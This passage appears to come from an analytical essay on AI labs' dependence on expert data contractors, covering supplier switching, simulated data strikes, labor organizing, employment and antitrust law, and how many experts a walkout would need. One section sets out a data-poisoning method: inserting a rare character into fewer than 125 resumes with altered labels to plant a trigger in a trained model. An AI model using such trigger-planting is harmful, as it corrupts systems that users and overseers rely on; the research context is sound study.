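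None of these labs lost access to a whole profession or a rare specialty. When Google left Scale, the historians and scientists who had worked on its projects were still available, and many had just lost their income. Google needed to reach them, or people like them, through another company. Bianet lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that supply such people to the same group of labs. A contractor can sign up with several of these platforms.

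Suppose a lab gets its tasks about drug doses for newborns from 100 specialists, with 20 working through each of five suppliers. If one supplier closes and 15 of its specialists already have accounts with other suppliers, those 15 can keep working, and the lab needs to replace only five people. If all 100 specialists refuse to work, every supplier has the same shortage, so switching suppliers does not help. If half refuse, the suppliers have to compete for the other 50.

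Suppliers have a large reserve of people with ordinary expertise. Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2% of applicants. Some of the people it rejects are unsuitable, but Bianet describes people with doctorates who couldn't get a contract. Most of the experts already in Mercor's network do no work on its platform in a given week. A lab that lost a few hundred economists could probably find others, but the reserve may include very few people who can do the work McIntyre needs from elite red-teamers.

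Replacing a supplier also requires quality control, which Barber and Denain's interviewees considered harder than finding people. How quickly Google approached other suppliers is therefore better evidence about the market for contractors than about how long it took to get good data again.

### Why these cases may understate the damage

Companies tend to end contracts when leaving would cause them little delay, so the delays seen after they leave can understate what other customers would face. Suppose ten labs use the same supplier, and leaving would delay five of them by one week and the other five by thirteen weeks. If only the first five leave, their average delay is one week, but the average would have been seven weeks if all ten had left. Google and OpenAI chose to leave Scale after they had found other suppliers, which makes them more like the first five.

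Google had to respond quickly to the Meta deal, but it chose which contracts to move and when. A lab would not control the timing if experts refused to work. They might stop just before a major training run, and their work might be unavailable from every supplier at once.

Labs also have little reason to disclose that a shortage of expert data delayed a model, since the news would interest investors and competitors. A late release may have several causes, and a lab can often hide a shortage by releasing the model on time with less improvement in one field. The lack of a reported delay is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

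These cases are even weaker evidence about an automated lab. When Google left Scale in 2025, AI was doing far less research at the leading labs than it does now. More automation could have made the loss easier or harder to absorb, depending on the elasticity of substitution, and none of the cases provides enough information to estimate it.

### Evidence that would show dependence

A lab could settle part of the question by saying that it had postponed a model because it lacked expert data. A partial delay would also be informative, for example if a lab's medical contractors stopped working and its next model improved as much as usual at coding but hardly at all on new medical cases. The evidence would be stronger if competing labs kept their medical contractors and their models did improve on those cases, because the problem would then be less likely to lie in medicine itself.

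A lab might also return to a supplier it distrusted. If Meta had returned to Mercor before finishing its investigation, it would have been accepting a risk to its secrets in exchange for the work. OpenAI's decision to keep working with Mercor is weaker evidence that a lab would accept such a risk, because OpenAI has not explained how serious it thought the risk was.

Pay could provide a more precise measure. In the two-input model, if experts' hours fall by half while research stays the same, the value of an expert's hour relative to a unit of research is multiplied by:

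2^(1/elasticity of substitution)

The relative value is four times as high at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 times as high at an elasticity of 2. If the price of research stayed the same and labs competed for the remaining experts, pay that started at $150 an hour would rise to $600 at the lower elasticity and about $212 at the higher one. A small rise in pay after a large loss of experts would suggest that labs had found good replacements.

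Pay would have to rise more in the affected specialty than in similar ones, since growing demand could raise pay everywhere. If pay for cardiologists doubled after half of them left while pay for dermatologists stayed the same, the departures would be a likely cause. The pay cuts reported at Scale are not evidence that departures don't raise pay, because Scale's customers had left and its contractors were competing for less work.

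## Whether contractors could withhold their work together

No whole profession is known to have refused to work for a lab. Enough contractors would have to agree to stop, and stay out until the lab ran short of their work. Computer scientists have simulated how many people such an action needs, but only for website users. The evidence about contractors comes mostly from surveys, interviews and lawsuits.

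### Data strikes by users

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated what would happen if users of a film recommendation service deleted their ratings. They used one dataset with 1 million ratings from 6,040 people and another with 20 million ratings. For each of 16 strike sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users, they picked strikers at random, removed their ratings and retrained the recommender. They measured how many of the films people liked appeared near the top of its lists. Strikers could still use the service, but it showed them only the films with the best average ratings. They also simulated a boycott, in which participants left the service altogether.

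With all the ratings in the smaller dataset, the recommender found 77.4% of the films people liked. A boycott by 30% of users cut this to 53.9%, while a strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%. Still, the strike's 0.7-point loss was half the benefit of personal recommendations, because a list based on average ratings scored only 1.4 points below the full recommender. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's accuracy to that of a method from 1999.

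Strikes did less harm in the larger dataset. A strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit, but most of that loss fell on the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. Everyone else lost only 4.2%, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. Their loss reached 25.4% only when 77% of users went on strike. The larger dataset had so many ratings that the remaining users' tastes already covered most of what the strikers had contributed.

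Groups with unusual tastes had more influence on recommendations for people like themselves. When half the fans of horror films went on strike, recommendations for the other horror fans worsened about seven times as much as recommendations for everyone else. Both effects were well under 1%, and the general link between unusual tastes and influence depended on a few extreme groups. The result suggests that a strike's effect depends on which groups take part as well as how many people join.

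### Changing data together

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies people who keep supplying data but alter it according to a shared plan. In its experiments, a model learned to tag freelancers' resumes with up to ten computing skills. Members of the group inserted a rare dash-like character every 20 words and changed each resume's label to a skill the group had chosen. Fewer than 125 altered resumes, under 0.5% of the 25,000 used for training, consistently made the model assign that skill to any resume containing the character.

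When members could change the text but not the label, they had to alter about 10% of the resumes that already had the chosen skill to get that skill onto the model's list. Even then, they couldn't reliably get it into first place.

So few people were enough because almost nothing else in the data competed with their signal. For a model that fits its data perfectly, Hardt and colleagues' result implies that a collective able to change both text and labels needs at most this share of the data:

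share = u / (1 − S + u)

Here u is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data, and S is the success rate the collective wants. If one ordinary resume in 1,000 contains the character, the collective needs at most 1% of the data to reach a 90% success rate, or at most 0.1% if one in 10,000 does. Several groups acting at once could help or hinder one another, since *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the result depends on their sizes and how well their aims match.

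### From users to paid experts

These results apply poorly to a physician who writes rubrics about warfarin. In the simulation on the larger film dataset, most of the damage came from the strikers themselves getting worse recommendations, but a physician who withheld rubrics wouldn't get worse service. The effect on users who didn't strike is a closer comparison, and it was small in that dataset.

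The simulated strikers also withdrew their past ratings. Vincent and colleagues based this on the European right to have personal data erased, but a rubric is work that the lab has bought. *Data Leverage* (2020) notes that a data strike's effect depends on how far the law requires companies to delete or retrain their models. Contractors who went on strike could not make a lab do either, so it would keep the rubrics it already had.

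In one respect, the simulations could understate the effect of a walkout, because contractors' work may be harder to replace than film ratings. A film rating is one of millions and resembles many others, while a rubric on dosing for newborns might be the only one the lab could get that month.

The resume experiment is even less relevant to a walkout because its participants kept supplying data. Contractors who copied the tactic would have to submit deliberately false work, which could breach their contracts and, in medicine, harm patients who later relied on the model.

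Neither experiment tested whether people would take part. Vincent and colleagues considered 30% realistic because surveys had found that 28 to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. But choosing another brand is much easier than giving up a paycheck, so the figure is a poor forecast for contractors.

Hardt and colleagues do include a simple model of the decision to join. If a successful action is worth B to a member and costs her c, and people who stay out receive a fraction g of the benefit, joining pays only when:

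B > c / (1 − g)

Suppose a walkout would cost the physician $2,000 in lost work and bring her $5,000 in higher pay. If those who kept working got half the raise, the threshold for joining would be $4,000 in higher pay, so she would join. If they got 80% of it, the threshold would be $10,000, so she would keep working. If everyone got the same raise, no raise would be large enough to make joining worthwhile on these terms. Strike pay lowers the cost, and some people join out of principle. Still, an ordinary pay dispute among strangers is close to the hardest case in the model.

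### Who does the work, and why

Many data workers would struggle if they missed even a week's pay. Vermes cites 2025 research by the Communications Workers of America, a union, in which 22% of the workers said they had experienced homelessness because of low wages. In a study led by the labor researcher Tim Newman, about 86% had struggled to pay their bills in the past year and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. The union has an interest in showing poor conditions, and averages like these are a poor guide to specialists' circumstances. Scale's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour to physicians in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

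Some professionals need the work more than others. Bianet describes laid-off employees, underemployed writers and recent graduates, but also people with full-time jobs who do the work in their spare time. Someone with a salary could give up the extra income more easily, though she may also care less about the conditions. Katya, the former content marketer whose Mercor project ended within days, had been saving for the deposit on an apartment. 凤凰网 reports that she accepted her next project on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before it started, and worked until she had to sleep.

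Contractors often don't know whose model they are training. Katya's managers referred only to "the client". Anthropic said in a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025) that it uses several data work platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. A contractor who objected to one lab's conduct might therefore not know which projects to refuse.

Some people work through more than one platform. Infobae describes a former computing teacher in Venezuela who labeled images on both Hive and Remotasks with his 13-year-old son. I don't know how common this is among physicians or lawyers. Working through several platforms could help a campaign spread between suppliers, but it also lets people earn money elsewhere if only one supplier's workers go on strike.

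Contractors have mixed feelings about training a possible replacement. The thought of teaching a model to do her old job depressed Katya, but she enjoyed the project and thought it paid well. Oliveira Santos, a 25-year-old who writes mathematics problems for Surge, expects AI to take over the dull parts of her work and help with the hard ones. In *The army of fact-checkers marking AI’s homework*, she told Fortson (2025) that everyone in the field was probably wondering about replacement. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer Horgan (2026) called an invitation to join Mercor's network a "moral dilemma". These few cases aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that unease alone doesn't make people refuse. A person who refuses alone loses the income and has almost no effect on the project.

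### Attempts to organize

The labor journalist Hamilton Nolan points out in *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People* that contractors have no shared workplace and compete with one another for tasks. After her project's workforce tripled, Victoria, one of Bianet's interviewees, saw new tasks disappear within seconds. She went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in her last two weeks. A contractor who refused a task in those conditions would have left it for someone else.

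Contractors on a project may share a Slack channel where they can talk, but managers can read it too. Victoria's colleagues worried openly there that one bad rating would end their work. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms let it close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Most of the workers in the feature that 凤凰网 translated asked for pseudonyms for fear of retaliation.

Some general raters and labelers have organized anyway. In early 2025, data workers in Kenya launched the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay, contracts and mental-health support. It gives scattered workers a public representative, but no AI lab is known to have signed a collective agreement with it. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) instead explores using European data-protection law to examine how companies treat moderators.

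In the United States, people who rated Google's search results for the supplier Appen campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union. In early 2023 they won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. Google ended its contract with Appen the following year, which put the raters' jobs at risk, though the timing alone doesn't show that the campaign was the reason. Raters at GlobalLogic later tried to organize with the same union. After GlobalLogic dismissed workers in 2025, two former raters filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organize. They said the company had dismissed them for speaking up.

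The Appen campaign is evidence that raters can win better pay without formal bargaining. It is much weaker evidence about whether a walkout would work, since the raters kept working while they pressed Google in public. A raise from one supplier also gives raters little protection, because Google could end the whole contract.

### Employment status and antitrust law

American law makes a walkout riskier for most data contractors than for employees. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to bargain collectively and strike, but it excludes independent contractors. A supplier that drops contractors for organizing doesn't break this law unless they legally count as employees.

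Contractors who agree on a price also risk violating antitrust law, which can treat them as competing businesses. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients as independent contractors, refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within weeks. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal price-fixing.

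The law is less settled than that case suggests. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race over pay even if they were independent contractors, because antitrust law exempts labor disputes. Data contractors resemble the jockeys in that they sell little besides their own labor. They might also have more protection if they refused work over how labs use AI rather than over pay, since the Supreme Court distinguished the lawyers from civil-rights boycotters who had not sought higher incomes for themselves. But few physicians would want to go to court over a side job. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues for collective bargaining by people who produce information.

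This is why lawsuits over employment status matter to a walkout even when the workers suing want only unpaid wages. The same lawyer, Glenn Danas, has sued Surge, Mercor and Scale. The three companies' cases are at different stages:

| Supplier | Claim | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Unpaid wages and expenses for workers in California | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval; no final ruling by November 17, 2026 |
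| Surge AI | Misclassification, unpaid training and overtime | In arbitration as of December 2025 |
| Mercor | Misclassification of lawyers, physicians and engineers, in Texas | Ruling of November 12, 2026 on arbitration and dismissal; text not public by November 16 |

Scale's settlement covers people who worked for it, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem or the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a summary by the law firm King & Siegel. Infobae reports that up to about $4.2 million may go to lawyers. The defendants deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. The settlement would therefore resolve past claims without deciding whether future contractors have a right to bargain.

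The plaintiffs in Texas allege that Mercor sets pay rates, controls hours and uses software to monitor workers' screens. Such control is evidence that a worker is an employee. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration, where each worker would have to bring a separate claim and one worker's win would not settle whether the others are employees. The class actions over Mercor's data breach, which PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes, mainly concern privacy.

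*AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports another suit, which claims misclassification on behalf of thousands of college students and others who trained AI models. Outside AI, *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* (Koo, 2026) reports that a gig staffing company that supplied delivery drivers agreed in October 2026 to pay $2.3 million and treat all its California workers as employees. A similar agreement at a data supplier would change its contractors' position far more than back pay alone.

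California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that she runs an independent business and works free of its control. Winning under that test would help contractors with state wage claims, but the federal right to bargain depends on a different test. Even if contractors did become employees, their employer would probably be the supplier rather than the lab. They could strike against Mercor, but OpenAI could still buy the same work from Surge.

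### How many people would have to refuse

The share of contractors needed for a walkout depends on how much spare labor the lab can find. If a lab needs N hours of work a week and qualified people would be willing to supply A hours, it runs short only when the share refusing exceeds:

1 − N/A

The table applies this to three hypothetical groups. The lab needs 1,000 hours of work a week from each. The last column assumes that AI takes over 94% of the work, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues that sent only 6% of comparisons to people.

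| Group | Hours available each week | Share that must refuse | Share if AI does 94% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 200,000 | 99.5% | 99.97% |
| Physicians and other credentialed professionals | 5,000 | 80% | 98.8% |
| Experts in a rare specialty | 1,200 | 17% | 95% |

General raters have the most experience of organizing, but they have the least power to stop a lab's work. A supplier can recruit replacements in many countries, stored comparisons cover much of what raters do, and AI raters already match them on many ordinary judgments. Even a walkout by tens of thousands of raters might cause only a few weeks of disorder while suppliers trained new ones. Raters have a better chance of winning a raise through publicity, as they did at Appen, because the customer may prefer to pay for a small raise than be embarrassed.

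Credentialed professionals are harder to replace, and many belong to medical societies or bar associations that could contact them without going through a supplier. If a cardiology society asked its members to stop training chatbots because it considered the products unsafe, it might persuade people who would never join a union. A joint demand for higher fees would more closely resemble the Washington lawyers' case. The lab could respond by raising pay, hiring some physicians as staff or having a model draft rubrics for the few who kept working. If higher pay increased the available hours from 5,000 to 7,500, the share that contractors would have to withhold would rise from 80% to 87%.

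In a rare specialty, far fewer contractors would have to agree to withhold their work. If the 1,200 hours in the table came from 40 experts working 30 hours each, seven refusals would leave the lab slightly short of the hours it needed, and 24 would leave it with less than half of them. The experts may already know one another, so they could organize in a single group chat. AI is also least likely to have good examples or reliable graders in their field. Once the lab's stored tasks had become too easy for its models, it might have too few salaried experts in the same specialty to write new ones.

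The same scarcity also gives each expert a reason to abandon a walkout. If the lab needed only a few more experts, it could offer each of them a large raise or a permanent job, which would be worth more to them than a collective agreement. A walkout in a rare specialty is therefore easy to start but probably hard to sustain unless the experts care about something other than pay. It would also affect only one field. To slow the lab's research as a whole, that field would have to be one the rest of the research depends on, such as computer security, or experts in several specialties would have to leave at once.

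A walkout by a lab's own staff would remove people who know how its training methods, code and computing clusters work, whereas contractors know things like how to treat a patient on warfarin. Both groups could still leave for the same reason, such as the release of a model they considered dangerous. The lab would then have fewer researchers to write tasks in place of the contractors, though the researchers' absence would matter less in work that AI could already do.
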